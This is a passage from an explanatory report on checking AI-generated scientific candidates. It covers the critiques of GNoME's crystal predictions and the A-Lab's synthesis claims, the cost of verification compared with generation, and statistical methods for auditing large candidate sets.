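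Putting similar metals on separate positions also makes a crystal less symmetrical, which gave Cheetham and Seshadri a way to look for the fault in the whole database. They compared GNoME's crystals with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of structures that chemists have measured. Only one of the 24 most common types of symmetry in the ICSD lacks a centre of symmetry (a point through which every atom has a matching partner on the opposite side), and it accounts for about 1% of the structures. In GNoME's database, the four most common types all lack a centre, and together they make up about a third of the entries. Some real compounds lose symmetry when they are very cold, but the reviewers saw no sign of this in the entries they had read. The comparison is good evidence that the ordering problem extends far beyond the first 250, though it doesn't show which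 crystals are wrong.

A few entries were strange in other ways. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and the proposed crystal contains whole fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect this happened because energies are difficult to calculate when one ingredient is a gas. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students would recognise another example, H₂O₁₁, as wrong.

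All ten of the randomly chosen crystals had a counterpart in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. Recognizing the match could require knowledge of chemistry, as with Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, a nitride of four metals. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly share positions in the crystal, and niobium would probably share them too. Counting the three as a single metal gives 16 atoms of it to 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, the same 4:2:1 ratio as in Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists have known since the 1960s.

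These matches show that the ten arrangements of atoms were already known, but most of the known counterparts contain different elements, so the ten compounds themselves may still be new. DeepMind told 404 Media that it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. That is a fair reply, since chemists find many new compounds this way and, as Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledge, entirely new structure types are rare. The reply is weaker for crystals like the nitride, whose supposed novelty depends on an ordering that probably wouldn't happen.

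The radioactive entries were much easier to find, because anyone can search a database by element. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium. About 6,750 of these contain actinium, although a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of that element. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the database. Many of these compounds may well be possible to make, so the objection concerns their usefulness. The A-Lab's developers used a simple filter to exclude the same elements from their list of targets.

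There was also no evidence that the other crystals were useful, because nobody had measured their properties. Cheetham and Seshadri found GNoME's possible lithium conductors for batteries encouraging but had doubts about their chemistry. Elements such as tellurium and iodine let lithium ions move easily, but compounds that contain them usually break down at the voltages a battery needs. Compounds with oxygen or fluorine withstand those voltages but hold lithium more tightly.

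They found "scant evidence" of compounds that passed all three tests. They had not yet seen a strikingly novel compound, though they expected the database to contain some. They judged most of the overall compositions credible and the underlying method sound. Their verdict is milder than the press coverage suggested and closer to DeepMind's description of the entries as candidates.

### How many of the crystals would be disordered

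Cheetham and Seshadri showed that false ordering was common but did not estimate how common. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, addressed the question by training machine-learning models on measured crystals from the ICSD, where 47% of nearly 220,000 entries have some disorder. The training set included only crystals measured at room temperature and normal pressure, and the only disorder it included was the kind in which different elements share positions. About 35% of its 118,684 structures were disordered.

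The researchers' models predict whether a compound will be disordered from its elements and their proportions. On measured crystals held back from training, the two main models were right 84% and 90% of the time, compared with 65% for calling every crystal ordered. The models classed 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals as disordered, according to Nature.

The exact range may be off. The held-back crystals came from the same database as the training crystals, but GNoME searched for compositions missing from existing databases, and the models may be less accurate on those. The broader conclusion, that most of GNoME's crystals would be disordered, is easier to accept because it agrees with the symmetry counts, which use no machine learning, and with Cubuk's own expectations.

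If a GNoME composition forms a disordered crystal, with its metals mixed, it may still be a compound that nobody has made. Its properties are the larger worry. The University of Bayreuth warned in a statement that most materials in the database could behave quite differently from the predictions. Johannes Margraf, one of the researchers, who works at Bayreuth, told Nature that ignoring disorder also produces false negatives, because some useful properties arise from the disorder itself.

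Both sides now agree that many of the listed structures are too orderly. They still disagree about what the word "material" should mean, so more measurements won't settle whether the entries should be called materials. Measurements could show how many of the compositions are both new and possible to make, but neither the review nor the disorder models can.

### The re-analysis of the A-Lab's powders

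The A-Lab dispute began with powders made in a laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them for four hours, grind the product and scan it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network identifies the crystals that the powder probably contains, and another program checks the result by Rietveld refinement, the fitting method that Juelsholt used on MatterGen's compound. If the target material makes up less than half of the product, the system tries another recipe.

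According to Chemistry World (2024), the A-Lab team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Staff obtained two more by regrinding or reheating samples by hand, bringing the total to 43. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the powder.

Palgrave raised doubts on social media soon after publication. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, contacted him, and they assembled a small team. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers all 43 products. The team recovered the X-ray data by digitising the plots in the A-Lab paper's supplement, then refined many of the patterns again with the same software the A-Lab had used. The digitised data were poorer than the originals and lacked the instrument settings, and the team did not present its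 own fits as definitive.

Their test was stricter than the A-Lab's. Besides requiring a good match between a target and a measured pattern, they checked whether known compounds, including leftover ingredients, would explain the pattern equally well. If so, they saw no reason to infer a new compound. They found four kinds of fault among the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

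| Fault | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to be meaningful | 18 |
| The team refined a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but someone had already reported the compound | 3 |

Many products had more than one fault, and only one of the 36 had none. The most common fault also appears throughout GNoME's list, though the evidence for it varied from powder to powder. In an oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony, the predicted ordering would produce a strong X-ray peak at 17.9 degrees. The measured pattern has no strong peak there, which is good evidence that the predicted crystal was absent.

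X-rays could hardly have shown whether an oxide of lead, tin and antimony was the predicted ordered crystal or a disordered version that chemists had described in the 1980s. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and therefore scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two crystals give nearly identical patterns. For a magnesium copper vanadate, the confirming peak should have appeared at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. In cases like these, the data give no reason to prefer the predicted compound to one that chemists already knew, though they don't refute the prediction.

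Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and that none of the three was new. Their standard for "new" was strict. It excluded CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only product with no fault, which mineralogists described as a natural mineral only after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper. The independent finding supports the prediction, even if the compound can't count as a discovery.

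Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who took no part in either study, largely agreed with the critics about the analysis. She told Chemistry World that the A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound and treated each new composition as a new compound. She also thought the approach was interesting and worthy of a leading journal.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He later told Nature that the A-Lab had made the compounds it claimed, without any information on how to make them. In his view, chemists comparing theory with experiment normally count a disordered version of a predicted crystal as a success.

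### What the A-Lab correction changed

Nature published the formal correction on 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that readers had misinterpreted their claims of novelty, and that they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

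The team also refined the X-ray patterns again by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, that it had mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. The manual analysis confirmed 36 of the 40, for a corrected success rate of 63% (36 of 57). For the other four, X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds.

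| | Original paper | Leeman and colleagues | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 3 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None reported | Not a separate category | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 5% | 63% |
| New to science | 41, as most readers understood it | None | No longer claimed |

The 36 products counted in the corrected paper are a different group from the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' list of faults. The earlier group contained only powders that were more than half target compound, and it included the two made with human help. The corrected count covers only the autonomous runs. It doesn't imply that the samples are pure, and many contain prominent by-products.

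Two careful analyses of the same powders gave success rates of 5% and 63%, and much of the gap comes from how they defined success. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product has the same crystal structure and overall composition, even when its atoms are partly disordered. One target was Ba₂ZrSnO₆, with zirconium and tin on separate positions. Leeman and colleagues interpreted that powder as a mixture in which 21% was BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, a known compound with the same composition but with the two metals mixed. They therefore concluded that nothing new had been made. Under the corrected paper's rule, the same 21% could count as the target.

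Some of the disagreement is about the measurements. Leeman and colleagues thought many of the original fits were too poor to identify anything. The A-Lab team now reports that, for each of its 36 successes, a satisfactory fit requires including the target. Its identifications are better supported than they were in 2023, because the team had the original data and outside reviewers checked the work. But the team was also judging its own results, and for many of the disputed compounds, its rule treats the target and the known disordered crystal as the same thing.

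The evidence is much clearer on the central question of whether the compounds were new to science, and the critics were right about it. In the revised supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier work on 42 compounds that the A-Lab made, made with human help, or may have made. For 38 of them, they cite an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition. They found no earlier report for the other four, but they expect one of those to belong to a known family. The summary line above the article in PubMed Central still mentions "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets".

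The remaining claim is that the A-Lab found working recipes for more than half of its targets without being given any, although only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried succeeded. That is useful to anyone building an automated laboratory, but it is a much smaller result than making 41 new materials in 17 days.

The two sides still disagree about whether a disordered product confirms the prediction of an ordered structure. Leeman and colleagues say it does not, because disorder can change a compound's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Ceder's standard seems reasonable for judging whether a laboratory can make a given composition, but it is much less suitable for someone who chose the crystal for a property that DFT calculated from its ordered form.

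### The carbon-capture materials

A third dispute was only about usefulness. Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology were looking for metal–organic frameworks that could remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. These frameworks are porous crystals built from metal atoms and carbon-based links. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, the project's 2024 paper, presents more than 38 million quantum calculations on thousands of them. The researchers picked more than 100 that they expected to bind carbon dioxide strongly. Chemists had already reported the frameworks, so nobody questioned whether they existed.

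Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that the candidates would not work for this purpose. He and two colleagues argue in *Correspondence on "The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery"* (2025) that the recommended structures are artefacts of the method. If they are right, the shortlist results from a fault in the calculations, and testing the frameworks one by one would be a slow way to find it.

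### Why a few experts were enough

Cheetham and Seshadri call it impractical to check almost 400,000 compositions by hand. They could still draw conclusions about the database because many of its errors had the same few causes. The reason a chemist doubts that terbium and samarium will separate applies to any entry that depends on separating two similar rare earths. Cheetham and Seshadri count 14 rare earths and yttrium as similar in this way, which gives 105 possible pairs, and zirconium and hafnium add another. The A-Lab's critics had only 43 products to examine, but they too found one fault shared by two-thirds of the claimed full successes.

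Experts do best to look first for shared faults, since each one can remove thousands of candidates or show that they need a different calculation. However, this method is poor at finding isolated mistakes, and it cannot show that the entries without a known fault are sound. A chemist who removed every compound that was radioactive or had a doubtful ordering would improve GNoME's list, but still wouldn't know what share of it was real.

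It is also hard to turn an expert's rule into software. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes an automated search that links ordered crystals to known disordered ones. In a sample of 50,000 GNoME crystals, the search found a known disordered parent for only 0.73%. The researchers who built it think the true figure is higher, because the reference data has gaps. When they inspected GNoME structures by hand, they found plausible disordered parents for many of them.

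## What it costs to generate a candidate and to check one

Cheetham, Seshadri and the A-Lab's critics needed no laboratory, because they were looking for faults in published results. Confirming that a candidate is valid usually costs more. Suppose that a project generates candidates for *g* each, checks every one for *v*, and finds that a share *b* of them (the base rate) are valid. Then

cost of one confirmed find = (*g* + *v*) / *b*

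If a candidate costs $1 to generate and $99 to check, and one in fifty is valid, each valid one costs an average of $5,000 to find. Making generation free would save $50 of that, while halving the price of a check would save almost $2,500. The total depends on what share of candidates is valid, but checking accounts for 99% of it in every case.

The formula assumes that the check recognises every valid candidate. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that generate, check and retrain, allows for a check that accepts only a share *r* of the valid ones. The cost per find becomes (*g* + *v*) / (*rb*), so a check that misses half of the valid candidates doubles it. The paper's version of *b* also excludes anything the system has already found, so *b* shrinks as the easy finds run out, and the cost per find rises even if *g* and *v* stay the same.

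The mathematician Terence Tao thinks AI has "driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Where that is true, a find costs about *v*/*b*, and only cheaper checks or better candidates can reduce that cost.

Filters supply better candidates to check. Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, while adding to Alexandria, an open database of computed crystals. They checked each candidate with a DFT calculation and counted it as a find if it was on the convex hull. In a random sample, 0.8% of candidates were on the hull, so each find took about 130 DFT runs. When a neural network picked the most promising candidates, 27% were on the hull, and each find took fewer than four runs. The network was choosing from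 more than 70 million structures, or about 490 for every DFT run. Even at ten seconds per structure, screening 490 of them would take less than an hour and a half, which is little compared with a DFT run.

### Prices in hours

Researchers seldom report these costs in money, so the table gives them in time. The DFT figures come from *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025), a study of magnesium. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describe the usual pace of laboratory work.

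| Step, for one candidate | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned energy estimate | Seconds | Pires and colleagues |
| DFT calculation, 8 atoms | 13.5 processor-hours | *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* |
| DFT calculation, 16 atoms | 70 processor-hours | The same study |
| Robotic synthesis and XRD | About 7 hours of the whole laboratory's time | Calculated from Szymanski and colleagues |
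| Ordinary synthesis and characterisation | Weeks to months | Pires and colleagues; Bisht and colleagues |

The computing time DFT needs rises quickly as crystals get larger. For a perovskite with 232 atoms in its repeating unit, *Accurate Crystal Structure Prediction of New 2D Hybrid Organic–Inorganic Perovskites* estimates about 200 hours on a supercomputer node per structure. A machine-learned model needed less than two and a half minutes on a graphics processor. DFT is less demanding than making a material in a furnace, but it has at times taken up as much as 45% of the processor time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, according to *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023).

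The machine-learned estimates also require a lot of computation before the first prediction. The training data for *DeFecT-FF* (2025), a model of defects in solar-cell materials, took about 20 million processor-hours to compute. Each prediction then takes about half an hour of processor time. Spread over a million predictions, the computation for the training data adds 20 processor-hours to each one. A generator therefore seems to need almost no computation only when its training data already exists or when people use it for an enormous number of predictions.

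Specialist time is the hardest cost to estimate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the refereeing of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems in mathematics. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three experts on each. If each expert spends eight hours on a review at $100 an hour (both figures are assumptions), checking one submission costs about $2,000. The organisers need new reviews for every new system they test, so they must either pay experts again or rely on their goodwill.

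### How long one A-Lab would need

The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days, or about 3.4 a day. At that rate, attempting all of GNoME's stable crystals would take

380,000 / (58/17) ≈ 111,000 days ≈ 305 years

Using the corrected count of 57 targets adds about five years to the estimate. Both estimates are of the time one laboratory would need to try every crystal, whether or not each attempt succeeded.

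The estimate is too low in some ways. Szymanski and colleagues chose targets that suited the laboratory. They had 432 candidates after excluding rare, toxic and radioactive elements and compositions they found in earlier synthesis records. Only 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team took 57 whose ingredients were readily available. Many GNoME crystals would fail those tests, so the A-Lab could not attempt them. Its four-hour heating was also too short for some targets, since slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 it failed to make. The 17 days also leave out the time people later spent refining the X-ray patterns by hand.

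In other ways the estimate is too high. The laboratory had four furnaces that held eight samples each, so one full load a day would have been 32 samples, but it averaged about 21. At eight minutes a scan, the diffractometer was measuring for less than three hours a day. Better scheduling might shorten the 305 years considerably, and thirty such laboratories would need about ten years.

The operating time per find depends even more on what counts as a find. By the corrected paper's rule, the A-Lab made 36 targets, or one for every 11 hours of operation. By Leeman and colleagues' rule, it made three, or one for every 5.7 days. If a find has to be new to science, Leeman and colleagues counted none, so the formula gives no result.

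### Why the backlog keeps growing

When candidates arrive at a rate *λ* and a laboratory checks them at a rate *μ*, the backlog after a time *t* is

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) + (*λ* − *μ*)*t*

If candidates arrive faster than they can be checked (*λ* > *μ*), the backlog grows as long as both rates hold. The Alexandria database held about 175,000 stable compounds in Cavignac and colleagues' paper and 193,416 by late October 2026. Suppose that 18,000 new candidates arrive each year. A laboratory like the A-Lab can attempt about 1,200 a year. With one such laboratory, the backlog would grow by nearly 17,000 a year. Fifteen would match the arrivals on average.

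Matching the average isn't enough, however. Candidates arrive irregularly and some tests take longer than others, and a laboratory that runs out of work one week can't use the lost time the next. In the simplest standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random test times, the average number of candidates waiting or under test is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* = *λ*/*μ*

A laboratory that is busy 90% of the time has nine candidates on hand on average, and one that is busy 99% of the time has 99. At 100%, the average is no longer finite. A laboratory therefore needs spare capacity or permission to discard candidates untested, so the choice of what to test first is important.

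### When checking is the cheap part

In mathematics, a candidate can be harder to generate than to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, which would mean that two different inputs could never give the same output.

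In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). The first takes a moment to confirm because when *x* and *y* are zero, every term disappears except the *z* in the first line. The other two take a few lines of arithmetic, and the determinant takes some algebra.

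In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a map this size could have 1,299 non-constant terms, which all have to cancel, and a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Their entry is dated the day the counterexample was announced, and checks in Lean appeared the same day.

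A proof of the Jacobian conjecture would have been much harder to check. In 2004 an expert spent about a hundred hours on a claimed proof of the two-dimensional case and declared it correct, but it turned out to have a flaw, as discussed on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Formal proofs make checking cheap for a much wider range of problems. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a program then checked the proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, a success rate of 3%, and the other models solved none. With a negligible *v*, the cost of a solution is

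$300 / 0.03 = $10,000

Two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and harder problems cost more. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the number of solved conjectures to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts. Even when ideas are almost free, in Tao's sense, a solution can be expensive if nearly all of them fail.

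Some human work remains even here. Bloom had to review 18 conjectures that software had translated into Lean, because a correct proof of a mistranslated conjecture would not resolve the original.

### What makes a claim cheap to check

| Cost of checking | Examples | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Less than finding | An explicit counterexample; a formal proof | A short calculation or an automatic proof check |
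| About the same | A DFT energy | Another DFT calculation |
| More than generating | A proposed crystal or drug; many AI-written proofs in ordinary language | An experiment or hours of expert reading |

A claim is easy to check when the candidate contains everything needed to test it. For example, anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by putting its numbers into the formula. A predicted crystal structure is harder to check because it comes without a recipe, and the result depends on how real atoms behave in a furnace. Broad scientific hypotheses are the hardest to check. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that some need years of experiments or instruments that don't exist yet.

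How hard a claim is to check depends more on its form than on its subject, as the two attempts on the Jacobian conjecture show. In materials science, checking that a crystal has a low calculated energy is much easier than checking that somebody can make it. A large set of candidate crystals can therefore be easy to check by the standard its developers report and very hard to check by the one its users care about.

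Whoever sets the rules can also shift work from checking a candidate to generating it. Adamczewski and Bloom's models had to write their proofs in Lean, which saved human referees work but gave the models more. A model may find a correct argument and still fail because it can't formalise it within the budget. A database that required a plausible recipe with every crystal would also shift some work to the generator, though somebody would still have to try the recipe.

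### Can automated laboratories close the gap?

Szymanski and colleagues built the A-Lab to close the gap between computer screening and synthesis, and they regard its rate of more than two materials a day as evidence that this is possible. Other automated laboratories are much faster. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, describes one that makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per working day. According to the review, running batches in parallel and working around the clock could raise that figure. Companies including Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in such laboratories.

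Google DeepMind concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage, and that experiments still have to wait for reactions to run and cells to grow. Bisht and colleagues write that someone has to interpret a synthesis result before it counts as evidence.

A laboratory can clear a backlog faster by adding furnaces and running more reactions at once, even if each reaction still takes four hours. Time is a bigger obstacle when each experiment depends on the last, as it did when the A-Lab used its failures to plan new recipes, and bigger still in biology, where a single round can take weeks.

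A more serious limit is the range of fields these laboratories suit. The thin-film laboratory is fast because it repeatedly makes the same kind of device and measures how well each one works. The A-Lab had to identify unfamiliar powders, and it handled only compounds that were stable in air. Neither design would transfer easily to experiments on animals, or even to the many crystals that react with oxygen or water.

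Interpretation is probably the hardest part to scale. The A-Lab's robots worked for 17 days, but the correction, which relied on refinement by hand, took more than two years to appear. Thirty more laboratories would produce powders thirty times faster, but without better automatic analysis, the backlog would mostly shift from the furnaces to the few people who can read the diffraction patterns.

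## Estimating the error rate of a large set from a small audit

In an audit, experts verify a sample to learn about the whole set. A few hundred checks can give a good estimate of how many of 384,870 crystals are valid. The number of checks needed depends on the precision the auditor wants and hardly at all on how many candidates the generator produced, so an audit can be feasible even when checking every candidate is not. It can't identify which of the unexamined candidates are valid.

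### Designing the audit

The auditor writes down what counts as an error before anyone looks at a candidate. Two teams obtained success rates of 5% and 63% from the A-Lab's powders largely because they disagreed about whether a disordered product counted as the target. For a list of crystals, an auditor might count an entry as an error if a chemist can match it to a known compound by letting similar metals share positions. Chemists can check this without lab work, but they would have to attempt a synthesis to find out whether the crystal can be made.

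Next, the auditor saves a dated copy of the set and numbers every entry. The estimated error rate applies only to that copy. GNoME's crystals, for instance, appear in a full database and in a much smaller archive, and an error rate measured in one may not hold for the other.

A random-number generator should then choose the entries. The auditor shouldn't just take the first few hundred, even if the list seems to have no order. Cheetham and Seshadri complained that the smaller archive reads like "a seemingly random walk through the periodic table", but neighbouring entries may still come from the same batch of calculations. The auditor can check the sample against a known property of the whole set. For example, about 11% of GNoME's crystals contain one of six scarce radioactive elements, so a random sample of 385 should include roughly 42 such crystals.

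If an expert can't judge one of the chosen entries, replacing it with an easier one would bias the result. It is better to keep the entry, mark it as undecided, and calculate the error rate twice, once counting undecided entries as valid and once as invalid.

The experts judging a candidate should not know where it came from or what anyone else has concluded about it. To hide the source of candidate crystals, the auditor can mix in known compounds in the same format, which also helps to measure the experts' own mistakes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films missing from the catalogue, showed its labellers an AI judge's verdict on each item and acknowledges that this pulls people towards the same verdict.

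Two experts should judge each candidate separately, because experts can disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist independently assessed 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether the criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

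Even the 86% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both judges called most of the criticisms correct and so would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this kind of imbalance and came to 0.82. For an audit, the low kappa is probably the more useful figure, because if nearly all candidates are invalid, two experts can agree on almost all of them and still disagree about the few that might be valid.

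The scientists spent 469 hours in total, or less than ten minutes per criticism. At ten minutes per verdict, two experts who each judged all 385 candidates would need about 128 hours in total. Many scientific candidates would take longer than ten minutes to judge.

### Sample size and intervals

The last step is to calculate a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in 95% of audits run the same way. For a margin of error *d*, the number of random entries to check is about

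*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of valid entries. The auditor doesn't know it in advance, but *n* is largest when *p* is one half, so using 0.5 is safe. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives *n* = 385. The formula doesn't include the size of the set. A small correction for sets of limited size gives the following.

| Entries in the set | Random entries to check for ±5 points |
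|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 |
| 2,047 | 324 |
| 10,000 | 370 |
| 384,870 | 384 |
| 2.2 million | 385 |

Extra precision is expensive, however. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many entries, about 1,540.

A margin of 5 points is also of little use if only 1% of the candidates are valid, since the audit may well find none. Suppose experts check 300 random GNoME entries and none is valid. If the true share is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* checks with no finds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The full set of 384,870 entries could therefore still contain about 3,800 valid crystals.

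A small random audit can easily miss a rare group entirely. More than half the time, a random sample of 300 GNoME crystals would include none of the 736 that outside teams had made.

The same reasoning applies when every check gives a positive result. Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten crystals at random and found a known counterpart for all of them. If only 74% of the database had known counterparts, a sample of ten would still give this result about one time in twenty. The result is therefore consistent with about 26% of the database, or 100,000 crystals, having no known counterpart. Ten checks are good evidence that most entries have a known counterpart, but too few to estimate closely how many don't.

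For results in between, small samples need an exact interval, calculated from the probability of each possible count. If 36 of 40 candidates are valid, the exact 95% interval is roughly 76% to 97%. If the true share of valid candidates were 76%, a result of 36 or more would happen about 2.5% of the time. If it were 97%, a result of 36 or fewer would be about as rare. The usual plus-or-minus formula would give 81% to 99%, which is too optimistic at both ends.

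This interval doesn't apply to the A-Lab's 40 reported successes, because Szymanski and colleagues re-examined all of them. They confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive, so between 90% and 100% of the reports were correct. The 40 were also not a random sample of any larger set. They were the successes reported from a list of targets chosen to suit the laboratory, which left out sulphides, for example. Another 40 successes from the same laboratory might turn out similarly, but the figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of the Materials Project or GNoME.

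### Correcting for expert error

The intervals above assume that experts are always right. If they are not, their mistakes can swamp the result when valid candidates are rare. The usual correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of valid candidates that the experts call valid, and specificity is the share of invalid candidates that they call invalid. The share they judge valid is then

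judged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rogan and Gladen published the solution for the true share in 1978:

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that experts judge 10% of a sample valid, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of valid candidates is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Among 1,000 candidates, 59 would be valid. The experts would accept 53 of these, along with 47 of the 941 invalid ones. Nearly half of the candidates they accepted would be invalid, even though they would judge about 95% of all candidates correctly.

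Specificity matters most here, and it is hard to measure. If the experts had judged 100 candidates known to be invalid and rejected 95, the exact interval for their specificity would be 89% to 98%. Across that interval, the corrected share would range from zero to about 9.5%, before allowing for other uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that includes this extra uncertainty when an AI model does the judging.

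Finding 100 crystals known to be invalid is hard because chemists seldom publish failures. An auditor could create some by corrupting real structures, but experts may reject those more easily than a generator's plausible mistakes. The measured specificity would then be too high, and so would the corrected share.

Kim and colleagues used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism. An AI model compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms, and people labelled 164 pairs to measure its errors. Its specificity was 96.8%, so it would wrongly match about 3% of the pairs that differed. The corrected overlap between two human reviewers was 3.4%, barely above that error rate. Between a human and an AI reviewer it was 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%.

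In some cases the formula gives unusable results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If the judges do little better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply. The correction is also useless if the judge never accepts or never flags anything. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an AI judge flagged no defects and people confirmed 23. An auditor who gets a negative or zero estimate should improve the judging before refining the statistics.

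### Near-duplicates

Generators often produce families of near-duplicates, such as one crystal structure with different rare earths swapped in. Experts can judge a whole family quickly once they understand one member, so it is tempting to audit families together. The drawback is that the second verdict adds little to the first. If each family contains *m* entries and the correlation between their verdicts is *ρ*, then *n* entries carry about as much information as

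*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0, one verdict is no guide to the next, and with *ρ* = 1, every family is entirely valid or entirely invalid. Thirty families of ten with a correlation of 0.5 give 300/5.5, or about 55. The worst-case margin of error grows from 6 points to 13. If none of the 300 is valid, the true rate could still be over 5%, or about 20,000 of GNoME's crystals, rather than 1%.

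This correction is for audits that sample whole families. If an auditor draws 300 of the 384,870 entries individually, and families have ten entries each, only about one pair will come from the same family, so the correction is unnecessary.

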